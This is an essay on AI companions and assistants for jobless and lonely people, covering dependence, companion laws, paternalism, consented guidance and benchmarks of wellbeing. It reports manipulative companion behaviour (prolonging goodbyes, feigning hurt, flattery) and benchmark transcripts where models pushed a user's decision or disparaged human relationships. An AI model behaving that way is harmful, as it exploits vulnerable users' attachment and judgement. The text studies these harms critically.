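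### Dependence and heavy use

Heavy use of something means spending many hours on it, which doesn't by itself make a person dependent. A person is dependent if they can't cut down when they want to, or if they become very distressed or unable to cope without it.

A company can't reliably identify people who depend on a chatbot by counting minutes of use. It would flag a retired translator who practises Portuguese with one for three hours a day, even if she then spends a fortnight in Lisbon without thinking about the chatbot. It would miss a man who talks to a companion chatbot for only twenty minutes a night but has tried to stop three times and couldn't sleep without it.

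Dependence isn't always a reason to stop using something, since people depend on glasses and on their spouses. Psychologists use the word "attachment" for a bond with someone who provides comfort and security, and the working paper on attachment lists four signs of it: people try to stay close to the other party, miss them when they are gone, turn to them when upset, and feel secure enough because of them to go out and do other things. The last sign is the most encouraging, because a man who feels braver after talking to an AI companion might finally call his old foreman, but it also has the weakest evidence. Attachment becomes unhealthy when people worry constantly about the relationship and keep seeking reassurance. A companion that acts hurt whenever they leave could encourage this.

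Regular users of Replika felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close relative, according to research the paper reviews. In a similar study, ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people they rated. So companions seem to create stronger bonds than assistants, though people who form such bonds easily may be more likely to choose a companion. The difference may shrink, since daily personal conversations made people more eager to confide in ChatGPT.

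### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

The company that owns a companion can change its personality overnight. When Replika removed a feature for erotic role-play, users who posted on Reddit became sadder, and more of them wrote as though their companion were gone. OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5 also upset people, but the signs of loss were weaker. Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than anything else they rated except a pet. People who post on Reddit are probably among the most upset, and people often misjudge how they will feel after a loss, but these reactions are still much stronger than ordinary annoyance at a software change.

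Losses can also happen unannounced. Ruan and colleagues cite a New York Times article about a woman in love with a version of ChatGPT whose memory of her reset after about 30,000 words. This happened roughly once a week, and each time she grieved as if after a breakup. Companies also go out of business, and the possibility alone may make dependent users anxious.

Losing an AI companion because of a company's decision is something like losing a job. In both cases, a distant company acts for its own reasons, and a person loses a routine and familiar companionship. Someone who loses a job and then comes to rely on a companion could go through this twice, and friends who were sympathetic about the job may not understand the second loss.

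Dependence also makes a harmful companion harder to fix. Any change that makes it less flattering or clingy will feel to some users like losing a friend, and they may demand the old version back. OpenAI faced both problems in 2025, first over HH and then when it restored the warmer tone. A company can reduce the harm by announcing changes weeks ahead, letting people keep their conversations and keeping the old version available for a while. If the old version is dangerous, the company may have to withdraw it at once, and should then offer human support to the people most affected. It is much easier to start with a companion that doesn't pretend to suffer when people leave.

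### What the law requires

In December 2026 the law on companion chatbots depends heavily on where a user lives and how old they are.

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first American state law specifically about the safety of companion chatbots for children, and it also gives adults some protection. Companies must make clear that users are talking to an AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300*, an analysis of a bill to amend the law, notes that they may not offer a companion without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs Bill Imposing Rules on Chatbots* (2025) adds that they must publish this protocol. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to limit sexually explicit content. TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots*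 reports that children must be reminded every three hours that they are talking to an AI, and that users who can show that a violation injured them can sue.

California's more recent measures also focus on children. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom did not sign a second bill, AB 1064, which child advocates thought would protect children better (CalMatters, 2025). In September 2026 he signed more laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

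New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people of any age during long conversations that they are not talking to a human. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a Chinese comparison of the two countries' approaches, argues that the New York and California laws treat AI as a neutral tool. In 辛's view, the laws let users decide how close to get to a chatbot and intervene mainly to prevent extremes such as suicide.

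The American laws do little to protect a jobless woman of 54 from manipulation. She isn't suicidal, and she already knows that her companion is software. Reminding her of that won't help when the companion tells her at midnight that it has one more thing to say. The participants in the goodbye experiment also knew that they were talking to an AI.

China has gone much further. Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe its draft rules as a significant move beyond the country's early focus on controlling online content, towards harms such as addiction. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that companies may not encourage emotional dependence, flatter users excessively, damage their real relationships or design a service to replace social contact. When a user asks to leave, the service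 must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This seems to rule out most of the tactics in the table.

Under other Chinese rules, a company must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use if a user shows signs of excessive dependence. It must also give notice before closing a service and offer older users guidance on healthy use. It may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

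The rules also have drawbacks. They require companies to suppress content that the government considers a threat to national security or "socialist core values", so a lonely user gets political censorship along with protection from manipulation. Terms such as "excessively catering to users" give officials a lot of discretion. Most fines range from about $1,500 to $15,000, which a large company would hardly notice, though the authorities can also order it to stop providing the service.

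The European Union has no law specifically about AI companions, but parts of its AI Act apply to them. Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that since 2 August 2026 the Act has required chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. Since February 2025 it has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Long-term unemployment might count as such a situation, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm, which a chatbot is unlikely to cause by delaying someone's bedtime once.

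The Chinese rules leave a gap for general assistants. The rules cover services that provide ongoing emotional interaction and exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions. But people who start with practical requests may come to confide in an assistant. It then serves as a companion, though the company may have no reason to reclassify it.

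## How far an assistant may push for a user's own good

A companion app that delays a user's bedtime serves the company that made it. An assistant could also push people for their own benefit, as Design C does when it signs unemployed people up for activities and messages them until they go. Its designers may mean well, and may even be right about what would help, but users can still object that nobody asked them.

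### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because one believes it will do them good. Interference includes force, lying, imposing conditions and withholding information that the person has a right to.

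Suppose the hotel receptionist asks her assistant for something to watch on Tuesday afternoon. If it falsely tells her that the streaming service is down so that she will go to her job club, it meets all three conditions. If it only mentions that the job club meets at two, it doesn't interfere. An employment service might have the assistant tell the same lie to save money on benefits. That would be at least as bad, but it wouldn't be paternalism, because the lie wouldn't be for her sake.

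People who accept some paternalism disagree about how far it may go. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge when nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage and let him go if he does, whereas a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Arneson (1998) explains in *Paternalism* that, for a soft paternalist, whether to interfere depends on whether the person's choice is substantially voluntary.

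A man may tell an assistant that handles his paperwork to cancel his benefits claim because he has misread a letter. A soft paternalist would want the assistant to wait until he has seen his mistake. But if he understands the letter and wants to cancel because he hates taking the money, a soft paternalist would want the assistant to send the cancellation.

Correcting how people pursue their aims is also different from correcting the aims. In Dworkin's example, a man is about to jump out of a window. Someone who corrects only means may restrain him if he believes he will float to the ground, but if he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only someone willing to correct his ends may do so. The receptionist wants hotel work, so an assistant that points out that her CV omits her two foreign languages is correcting her means. If she had decided to stop working and it kept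 trying to change her mind, it would be correcting her ends.

Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes mistakes by a person's own standards from mistakes by someone else's, but it counts the standards of her "true" or "ideal" self as her own. This makes the distinction easy to blur, so an assistant could claim that deep down she wants to be useful and that watching television is a poor way to do it. If someone else gets to describe her true self, almost anything she wants for its own sake can be treated as a mistaken way to get something else.

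### The argument for steering

The case for pushing people who have no job to go to has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Unstructured days harm people.
2. People often don't see the harm coming.
3. An assistant that has known someone for months can see the pattern.
4. It should therefore steer them towards better days, even if they would rather it didn't.

The philosopher Sarah Conly defends much stronger measures than this. In *Against Autonomy*, she observes that people usually respond to overeating, debt and poor saving by urging one another to show more willpower. She thinks our mistakes are too persistent for that to work. According to Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, she would allow coercion when its benefits exceed its costs, and denies that freedom of choice always rules it out. The receptionist has resolved every Sunday since March to start getting up at eight.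 She already knows that she should, so on Conly's view another reminder would achieve little.

Conly writes about governments, which voters can remove and courts can overrule. Neither check applies to a company's assistant, so her argument would need an extra step to justify coercion by software. But each premise of the milder argument also has problems.

Unstructured days harm people on average, but most retirees are content, and most differences in mental health have other causes. An empty week is therefore weak evidence of how a person is doing.

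Good average results can also hide harm to individuals. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) reviews evidence that calorie labels affect people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it, some of whom may just feel ashamed. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. A daily prompt to leave the house could go wrong in the same way. A conscientious retiree who was happy in her garden might obey it, while a depressed man might ignore it and count it as another failure.

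**People often don't see the harm coming.** The men of Marienthal put tasks off until after lunch without meaning to lose the day, and many people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks noticed only then that their social lives improved. But some people like being idle and know what they are choosing. Sunstein reports that some opponents of paternalism argue that a person who seems weak-willed may just really like brownies, and that people have a right to make mistakes and learn from them.

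Conly replies that she wants to help people reach their own goals, not impose goals they don't share. *Coercive paternalism and back-door perfectionism* (2014) accepts that this may justify some coercion, but warns against defining error so broadly that knowingly risking one's health always counts as a mistake. Similarly, someone who assumes that every healthy adult wants a full week will conclude that anyone with an empty one has made a mistake.

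**An assistant can notice patterns that a user misses.** Mill thought people know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do. In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein argues that AI could make up for people's lack of information and their biases while leaving them free to choose. An assistant may well remember better than the receptionist how often she has skipped the job club.

The assistant still sees only part of a user's life, and probably an unrepresentative part, because she turns to it when she is bored or worried. An afternoon spent laughing with her neighbour goes unrecorded, so after six months the assistant may have a detailed account of her worst hours. It could fill the gaps by reading her messages and following her location, but few people would accept that much surveillance in return for everyday advice.

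More data would also not settle a question of values. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, asks who decides whether something is a bias or a preference. A user who takes a two-hour lunch may have poor self-control, or she may simply be enjoying the meal. If the system decides which it is, it sets the standard by which it then corrects her, and she may feel that she is becoming more sensible when she is only becoming more like its model of her.

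**It should therefore steer them.** This conclusion does not follow from the three premises, even if all are true, without a further claim about when people may interfere with one another. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may control what a person does only to protect other people. He wrote that the person's own good is "not a sufficient warrant". He applied this to the pressure of public opinion as well as to the law, so he would very likely have applied it to an app that nags its users.

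In 1972 Dworkin answered that interference for a person's own good is defensible in a significant range of cases. Mill himself would not let people sell themselves into slavery, since that would end the freedom he wanted to protect. Missing a job club is very different, because it leaves the receptionist just as free to choose the next day.

### One adviser for millions of people

Mill also valued "different experiments of living" because people are fallible and a society learns from having members who live in different ways. A mother who nags her son to take up running affects one household, but if an assistant with a hundred million users favours morning walks, a great many people will start taking them. If the advice is bad, fewer people will be living in other ways that could show it.

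Some researchers inside the industry share the worry. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because nudging so many people at once could have an outsized effect on society. Laukkonen and colleagues warn against filtering everyone's advice through a single institution's values.

Leaving people alone isn't neutral either. Rozenshtein, who has since joined Anthropic, notes in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026) that Anthropic's constitution treats the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern, while many traditions give priority to family or community. A grandmother whose children have always helped decide how she spends her week may find it odd, or rude, when an assistant keeps asking what she wants for herself. The assistant would do better to ask how her family usually makes these decisions.

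The Cosmos Institute essay attributes to Mill the view that people develop judgement by using it, as they develop muscles. It warns that someone who lets a system make every significant choice for ten years may still be free to overrule it but no longer be able to do so sensibly. The essay cites an experiment in which high-school students with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work, then 17% lower in an exam without it. Schoolwork is a poor guide to how adults run their lives. But if Jahoda was right that people lack practice at structuring their own time, an assistant that gives them a new timetable every morning will not provide that practice.

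### Nudges

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed using nudges to help people without forcing them. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people choose, without removing any option or making it much more expensive. For example, a school cafeteria can put fruit at eye level, or an employer can enrol staff in a pension automatically and let them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off by their own judgment.

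They also point out that some nudging is unavoidable, and this is plainly true of an assistant. When a retired man asks what he could do on Thursday, the assistant has to list something first, and he will probably pay most attention to that. If he has said he would like to meet people, putting the walking group above the television schedule is a fairly innocent nudge.

Dworkin describes two objections to nudges that apply here. People often don't know that someone is nudging them, and many nudges exploit a weakness, such as the tendency to stick with whatever is already in place. An assistant can meet the first objection by explaining the order of its list in half a sentence, and the nudge may still work. In research on end-of-life care, a default had just as much effect when people knew that someone had chosen it for the influence defaults usually have. The second objection is harder to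 meet. If the man goes walking only because declining takes three taps, the assistant has relied on his laziness and given him no better reason to go.

Unlike a cafeteria shelf, an assistant can follow up with a person. It can bring up the walking group again on Friday and change its wording based on what worked last time. At some point the repeated nudge becomes pressure, even if every message is gentle and the user remains free to refuse. Sunstein calls a system moderately paternalistic when it puts real obstacles in people's way, such as extra clicks or repeated questions about whether they are sure, and highly paternalistic when it forbids the alternatives or makes them extremely hard to choose.

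Developers are not good judges of their own nudges. Dworkin's encyclopedia entry cites experiments in which people on the left and right approved of a nudge when the example served their own side's cause and objected when it served the other side's. A developer who loves her job may likewise see a push towards work as help and a push towards early retirement as manipulation.

Sunstein (2014), in *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism*, argues that making people choose for themselves when they would rather not is also paternalistic. A carer who has been up since four may want the assistant to pick a supper and order it. Asking her to weigh five options for the sake of her autonomy would be unkind and would ignore her decision to let the assistant choose.

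### Whether an imposed routine can work

Steering users may also reduce the benefit it is meant to produce. People who chose to be without a job tend to do better than those who were forced into it. If having chosen one's life is part of what makes it good, an assistant that imposes a routine takes away some of that good. A man might get less from a walking group if he feels that his assistant pushed him into it than if he had chosen it himself.

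This suspicion is reasonable, but the comparisons support it only weakly. They concern large decisions, such as whether to retire, and don't directly measure the effect of who plans an ordinary day. A woman who chose to retire may not care at all that her sister pushes her to go to aqua aerobics. People who chose their situation also tend to be richer and healthier, and researchers could only partly adjust for this.

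Some imposed structure clearly helps people. Employers impose hours, tasks and colleagues, and people generally do better with these than without them. Students also found more errors when experimenters set their deadlines than when the students set their own.

The evidence is consistent if people need to agree to an arrangement but don't need to choose every part of it. A nurse who must be on the ward at seven didn't choose the hour, but she did take the job and can resign. Everyone in the new Marienthal programme could refuse a job without losing benefits, and none refused. Neither that trial nor the refugee camp trial included a group that was forced to work, so they can't show how much the freedom to refuse contributed to the results. A direct test would be to give unemployed people the same weekly activity, letting half of them choose it and assigning it to the rest.

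### Consented guidance

Laukkonen and colleagues make much the same distinction between consented guidance, in which users authorise a system to help align what they do now with their own higher-order goals, and technocratic imposition, in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. They compare a good assistant to a lawyer or doctor, who knows more than the client and may argue with her but leaves her the final choice. Users should be able to choose either a system that simply follows instructions or one that holds them to their long-term aims.

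Guidance that a person has agreed to is not paternalism under Dworkin's definition, because lack of consent is one of his three conditions. An assistant can therefore do much more for someone who has asked. It can call the receptionist at eight and mention the job club again at noon, which would be intolerable if she hadn't requested it.

Much then depends on what counts as agreeing. A box that a company has already ticked is not good evidence of what anyone wants, and permission to push someone about job applications does not cover remarks about her drinking. The receptionist should be able to state the goal in her own words, say what the assistant may do about it and set a date when the permission expires. The date matters because, if *Brave New Nudge* is right, her goals may drift towards the assistant's the longer she follows its advice. When the permission expires, the assistant could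 show her what she wrote at the start and ask her to write the next version before it suggests anything.

The most difficult question is when a system might resist what a user wants now for the sake of her long-term flourishing. Laukkonen and colleagues raise this question but leave it open, calling it underexplored. Even if a user has agreed to guidance, it will come up sooner or later, when she changes her mind.

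### Sunday's request and Tuesday's

On Sunday evening the receptionist asks her assistant to make sure she goes to the job club on Tuesday. She warns that she will try to get out of going and tells the assistant not to let her. At one o'clock on Tuesday she tells it to stop bothering her.

The simplest rule is to obey the latest instruction. Askell and colleagues say that later instructions generally take precedence, though not always, since a user may set up a game whose rules govern what follows. The rule allows for the possibility that she knows something on Tuesday that she didn't know on Sunday, such as that her hip has flared up. It also ensures that no one is stuck with an assistant that won't listen. But it makes Sunday's request pointless, because she made that request specifically to deal with Tuesday's.

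The opposite rule is to hold her to what she said first, which respects her knowledge of her own habits. But this assumes her judgment was better when she made the promise, and she may have made it out of guilt after a relative asked whether she had found anything yet. The assistant also can't take her to the library. To enforce the plan, it would have to keep messaging her, lock her other apps or threaten to tell someone, even though she now objects and is the one who has to live with the plan.

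Under a third rule, the assistant would follow whichever instruction she gave when she was calmer and more reflective. This rule comes closest to what she would endorse on reflection. But the assistant would have to judge her state of mind from a few typed words, and it could dismiss any instruction it disliked as the product of a mood.

It is better for the assistant to ask her on Sunday, when she makes the request, what it should do if she wants to back out. She might decide that it should remind her once of her reason for going, ask whether anything has changed, and wait ten minutes. If she still says no, it stops. She can also cancel the whole arrangement at any time, without the wait, with a phrase she chose beforehand.

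Under this rule, her request on Sunday carries some weight, but she still decides on Tuesday. The rule resembles the contractualist defence of paternalism that Dworkin describes, in which interference is acceptable if we would agree to it in advance with suitable knowledge and motives. Here, though, the assistant has actually asked for her agreement. Ten minutes and one reminder may not get more people to the library, and it would take a trial to find out. Some people will want more force than this, and they can arrange it with a friend, who can hear in their voice whether that day is different.

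The assistant can be a little more stubborn when an instruction is hard to reverse. If the receptionist tells it on Tuesday to withdraw from a job interview, it can reasonably ask her to confirm that evening, provided the hotel doesn't need an answer sooner. Waiting a few hours does her almost no harm, and she may not be able to get the interview back. If she insists that it write to the hotel now, it should.

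### From asking to refusing

An assistant has many options between silence and force. The table puts the main ones in rough order of how much they interfere.

| Response | Example | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks a man whether he wants to work again | Nearly always, if he is free not to answer |
| Offer a real option | Mentions Saturday shifts at a hotel nearby | When it fits something the user has said |
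| Note a pattern once | Observes that she no longer talks about the choir, and asks if she meant to stop | When the change is clear and touches something she cares about |
| Follow an agreed plan | Repeats Sunday's reason and waits ten minutes | With her prior consent, and a way out |
| Pause before acting | Checks that a man has understood a letter before cancelling his claim | When a mistake would be costly and hard to undo |
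| Refuse | Won't help someone plan to hurt himself | When helping would contribute to serious harm |

After pointing out a pattern once, an assistant should not raise it again unless something changes. If a user says she stopped going to choir because she was tired of it, the assistant should not bring it up later in a more concerned tone. It may return to the subject if, for example, she says she misses singing.

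Refusing is at the bottom because it leaves a person without help but doesn't stop them from acting. Askell and colleagues say that Claude should respect a person's decision to do something legal but very dangerous, though it can express concern. They also say it should tell people what it won't do so that they can look elsewhere, and never deliberately do a worse job while implying that it is doing its best. An assistant that dislikes a man's plan to spend his redundancy money on a boat may say so, but if it helps him look for one, it must not deliberately pick bad options.

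### Four hard cases

A 34-year-old man plays games for ten hours a day, lives cheaply in a flat he inherited, and tells his assistant that he has never been happier. The worry is that he has stopped wanting what he thinks he can't have, and that at 50 he will have no savings or work history. But he knows what he likes, his friends are in the game, and hardly anyone would worry about a man of 70 who spent ten hours a day on chess. Much of the unease about him comes from the norm that people should work.

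Suppose a man without a job plays a video game ten hours a day and asks an assistant how to beat a difficult level. The assistant should ask him once what he would like the next few years to look like, and mention a real alternative if he seems interested. If he says he wants more of the same, it should help him with the game. Askell and colleagues suggest picturing a thousand different people sending the same message, and nearly everyone who sent this one would just want to beat the level. If he asks whether ten hours is a lot, the assistant should tell him it is. If his daughter is missing meals while he plays, the assistant may press him about her, because that would be protecting someone else, which even Mill allowed.

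A 79-year-old widow wants only conversation from her assistant. She talks to it every evening about her husband, and has twice turned down the lunch club. The experiments on daily AI conversation give some reason to fear that this will leave her lonelier, and she can't easily tell that herself. But the effects were small on average, she is grieving, and her answer about the lunch club was clear.

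If a woman would rather talk to the assistant than go to a lunch club, the assistant should talk to her and not limit the conversation to push her out of the house. It can ask about the people in her stories, and if she keeps mentioning a friend of her husband's, it can ask whether she would like to ring him. The company profits when she keeps talking, so it needs some way to show that respect for her choice isn't just an excuse. One check is whether the assistant also respects her choice to stop. If it accepts her refusal of the lunch club without argument but coaxes her to stay when she says goodnight, the company cares more about keeping her talking than about her autonomy.

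*A user sliding into depression.* Over six weeks, a man who lost his job in the summer has stopped cooking, dropped his Thursday football and begun to say that nothing is worth the effort. He asks the assistant to cancel everything in his calendar. A soft paternalist has a stronger case for interfering here than with the gamer, because depression may be distorting the man's judgment, and we might all agree in advance to some interference in such a state. But low mood doesn't make an adult incompetent, the assistant may be mistaking exhaustion or grief for illness, and being managed by software could make him feel even less in control.

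The assistant should tell him plainly what it has noticed and ask how he is. It can offer to cancel this week and leave next week alone, or to help him make a doctor's appointment. Unlike with the gamer, it should raise the matter again if he gets worse. If he still wants the calendar cleared, it should clear it. If he may be in danger, it should ask him directly about suicide, urge him to contact emergency services or a crisis line, and help him do so. Askell and colleagues want Claude to refer people to emergency help when there is a risk to life, whatever the business running the app has instructed.

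It is harder to decide whether an assistant should ever contact someone about a user without the user's permission. A call could save the user's life, but false alarms could bring police to people who were only sad, and others would then stop confiding in the only listener they have. The best arrangement is for users to name a person while they are well and say when the assistant may contact that person. A company can also justify an exception for immediate danger to life, because death is irreversible, but it should tell users about the exception before they start to confide.

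*An assistant from the benefits office.* The office gives every claimant a free assistant that helps with forms and applications, and can report to the office what they tell it. Officials have respectable reasons to want these reports, since they have to account for public money and could spot people who need help before they miss a deadline and lose a payment. For some claimants, it may be the only good assistant they can afford.

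A claimant who tells the benefits office's assistant that she was too low to apply for anything last week may lose money for saying so. She will soon learn to say less, and then the assistant can't help her. Her consent means little if refusing the assistant puts her benefits at risk. Once the office uses the assistant to enforce the rules, it is no longer pushing her only for her own good, so a defence of paternalism doesn't cover it. Askell and colleagues allow businesses that deploy Claude to restrict what it does for users, but not to turn it against users' basic interests. Laukkonen and colleagues, drawing on Sunstein, accept that governments may set specifications for some public uses, provided that the aims are transparent, someone is accountable and users have a real choice.

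The office should therefore supply the assistant but have no access to the conversations. The claimant can send the office a record of her applications after reading and approving each entry. She should be able to use a different assistant without penalty. If the law still requires certain things to be reported, the assistant must tell her what they are before she types anything, and remind her when the conversation comes near one of them.

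In Marienthal, the authorities stopped a man's unemployment relief after he earned a little money playing his mouth organ. Someone in his position today might ask the benefits office's AI assistant how much they can earn from busking before losing any benefits. They need an accurate answer, and they need to be able to ask without the question going on their file.

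## How to measure whether an assistant helps

A claimant who asks an assistant how much he can earn from busking will learn from his next payment whether the answer was right. It is much harder to tell whether the assistant has made his year better. Researchers can examine a single reply, a pattern of use over several weeks, or a whole life. Single replies are by far the cheapest to study, so most published scores rate those.

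### Scoring replies

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) describes the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests how well AI models' answers support a good life. Its 1,229 questions cover character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three-quarters have a fixed correct answer, and many of these test medical knowledge or moral judgement. The rest are open-ended, such as how to divide up retirement savings. Other AI models, instructed to act as experts in each area, judge the open-ended answers with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the advice is actionable. If an answer about savings recommends talking to one's family, the relationships judge scores it too.

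The overall score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven area scores and takes the seventh root. A zero in one area would make the total zero, but milder weaknesses lower it only slightly. OpenAI's o3, the highest-scoring model in 2025, scored 43 out of 100 on faith but 72 overall; its ordinary average would have been 73.

Gloo directed the research, and its *FAI Insights Report* (2026) covers 36 models tested in June. The best scored 83 or 84, below the somewhat arbitrary 90 that the benchmark's developers set as the standard for strong performance. Small differences between models mean little. GPT-5.1 fell from 83 to 79 in about half a year, partly because its accuracy on the fixed-answer character questions dropped from 83% to 37%. Gloo admits that these questions need improving and that the judge models may have changed in ways it can't see. Scores also depend on whose idea of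 a good life the judges apply. On a Christian version of the benchmark, the average score for faith was 50 instead of 80.

The scoring also gives an answer that only defers to someone else the same minimum score as a harmful one. This is a problem for people who need company. If a lonely man asks about growing leeks, the best answer may be to suggest that he ask the woman who runs the allotments.

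A newer and much larger test, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), examines conversations instead of single answers. An AI playing a user had 48,540 conversations with ten models, each up to six turns long. The simulated user often pushed for a bad response, and another AI judged the result against one of 809 criteria taken from 26 benchmarks. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests that looked for one, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests that looked for one.

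Two of the conversations could easily involve someone without a job. In one, a user was weighing a dull but stable job against an offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had the best overall results, first gave a sensible way to compare the two, but when the user grew impatient, it told them, "Turn down this offer." In the other, a user felt that their sister didn't listen. Gemini 3.7 Flash first explained that an AI doesn't understand people as humans do, then called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

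These conversations were stress tests, so the failure rates don't measure how often models behave this way in ordinary use. For example, Rumage (2025) reports that most chatbots in the original test of HumaneBench, one of the 26 benchmarks, behaved safely by default but were easy to steer into manipulative or harmful replies.

Some of the criteria are also doubtful. Every model failed every test of whether it avoided intruding on a user's planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the criteria before blaming the models. This doubt matters here because planning is much of what an assistant could do for a person with an empty week. When several human experts applied four criteria to the same conversations, pairs of them agreed between 44% and 73% of the time. The AI judge matched the majority of experts in 83% of cases, which is respectable, but a majority verdict is less convincing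 when the experts disagree this much.

The MIT Media Lab publishes an "AI Nutrition Label" that gives AI models school-style grades. GPT-5.6 Luna has a B− overall but a D− for promoting agency and an F for promoting learning. For a job seeker who wants to get better at interviews, the learning grade would be more informative than the overall grade.

The label describes models that researchers reached through a programming interface, but the apps people use may add memory, different instructions or extra safeguards. Transluce, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in a mental health crisis, obtained special access from three companies to study how the apps differ from the models.

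An assistant could get a perfect grade without helping. Suppose the hotel receptionist has a kind, honest and sensible conversation with her assistant every evening for thirty days. A judge who grades each conversation separately could pass all of them and miss that she spent every evening that month at home.

### Patterns of use

A company can see some of this in its own records. It can check whether the receptionist now chats on Wednesdays, when she used to ask for the bus times to choir, whether she returns to messages she drafted to other people or abandons them, and how long she stays after saying goodbye. These patterns are more informative than her total minutes. When Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI assistants for two weeks, loneliness fell further among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but their usual daily time with AI made no difference.

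Usage records cover only what happens in the app, so someone has to ask people why they stopped using it. An unemployed receptionist who sends no messages for two weeks may have found work, gone into hospital or switched to a competitor.

### Asking people about their lives

Psychologists have two main questionnaires for measuring the latent functions of work, and Paul and colleagues describe both. The Access to Categories of Experience scales have three items for each function. The Latent and Manifest Benefits scale is longer, with six items for each function and six for money. The table paraphrases the kind of statement people rate on the longer scale. Its last column gives a way an assistant could raise the score without providing what a job does.

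| Function | Typical statement | How the score could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time structure | My days usually have things at set times | Reminders for tasks that nobody is waiting for |
| Social contact | I often have the chance to mix with people | A user who counts the AI as company |
| Collective purpose | I contribute something to society | Exaggerated praise for small efforts |
| Status | People value me and come to me for help | A companion that pretends to need advice |
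| Activity | I usually have plenty to do | More series to watch |

Researchers who use the scale to study AI should state at the top of the page that "people" means human beings. The scale dates from 2005, when there was no need to specify this.

The psychologists Bond and Feather published a more detailed measure, the Time Structure Questionnaire, in 1988. Its 26 questions include whether people follow a daily routine, whether they drift aimlessly, and whether they finish what they start. Some questions measure purpose or persistence more than routine, so a depressed man with a full diary could score badly. A man who does crosswords alone at nine every morning could score well on the routine questions, even though nobody would notice if he stopped. Researchers should therefore report the routine questions separately and, because Jahoda had obligations in mind, add one about how often another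 person expects the respondent somewhere.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's flourishing measure is broader, with two questions on each of five areas: happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships. People rate, for example, how worthwhile the things they do seem, and whether they can give up some happiness now for more later. A longer version adds one question about worry over living expenses and one about worry over safety, food or housing. That makes only twelve questions, which people can answer every month without much trouble. However, the measure doesn't cover status or time structure, and someone who has stopped hoping for friends may truthfully report being content with their relationships.

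The choice of questionnaire can determine whether an AI seems to help. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who used AI for social purposes into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. The closer the bond, the more cared for and connected people felt, but the groups differed little in loneliness. A company that measured only the feeling of connection could report a great success. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether the AI affected either connection or loneliness.

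### Counting what people do

Ruan and colleagues want to combine people's own reports with behavioural and official records, partly because someone can lose touch with others, and lose practice at dealing with them, before feeling lonely. Three counts would suit people without jobs: how many times they showed up when another person expected them at a set time, how many different people outside the household they talked to face to face for at least five minutes, and how many hours they spent helping others, including relatives.

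Counting what people do can correct their mistaken impressions of it. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who had given up AI for a fortnight reported much lower use than the comparison group. Among those who shared their usage records, the records showed no clear difference, so people may have overestimated how much they had changed. But it is still necessary to ask people how they are doing, because a carer who spends sixty hours a week helping her husband would rank highest for hours spent helping others, yet may be close to collapse.

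Counting also intrudes on people's privacy. A phone that records where a man goes could confirm that he reached the food bank on Friday, but it would also record his visits to a clinic, a church or a former wife. An assistant that reads his messages to count his friends also reads what the friends wrote, without their consent. If the employment office obtained the record, it might decide that a man who volunteers for twenty hours a week isn't available for work.

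A weekly text message in which people type three numbers would reveal far less. Researchers could check a small random sample with activity organisers, if the participants agree, and store the numbers separately from any conversations. Some people would still exaggerate, but more intrusive methods also have gaps because many people refuse them. Only 326 of the 442 people who answered Zhao and colleagues' last survey shared their usage records.

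### A trial for people out of work

These measures can't show what would have happened without the assistant, so a trial is needed. Researchers could recruit unemployed people who want a job, record their answers and counts, and then randomly assign them to three groups for six months. The first group would get a normal assistant. The second would get the same assistant with the same memory, but instructed to help people find roles outside the app, such as a Saturday shift, a repair workshop or a job club. The third would get no added assistant but could keep using any AI they already had, because a ban would be hard to enforce and would make them unlike other unemployed people.

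Comparing the two assistants would show whether the search for outside roles helps, since they would otherwise be identical. The group without an added assistant is still necessary, because if people with the role-finding assistant did better than those with the normal one but no better than this group, that would probably mean the normal assistant had done harm.

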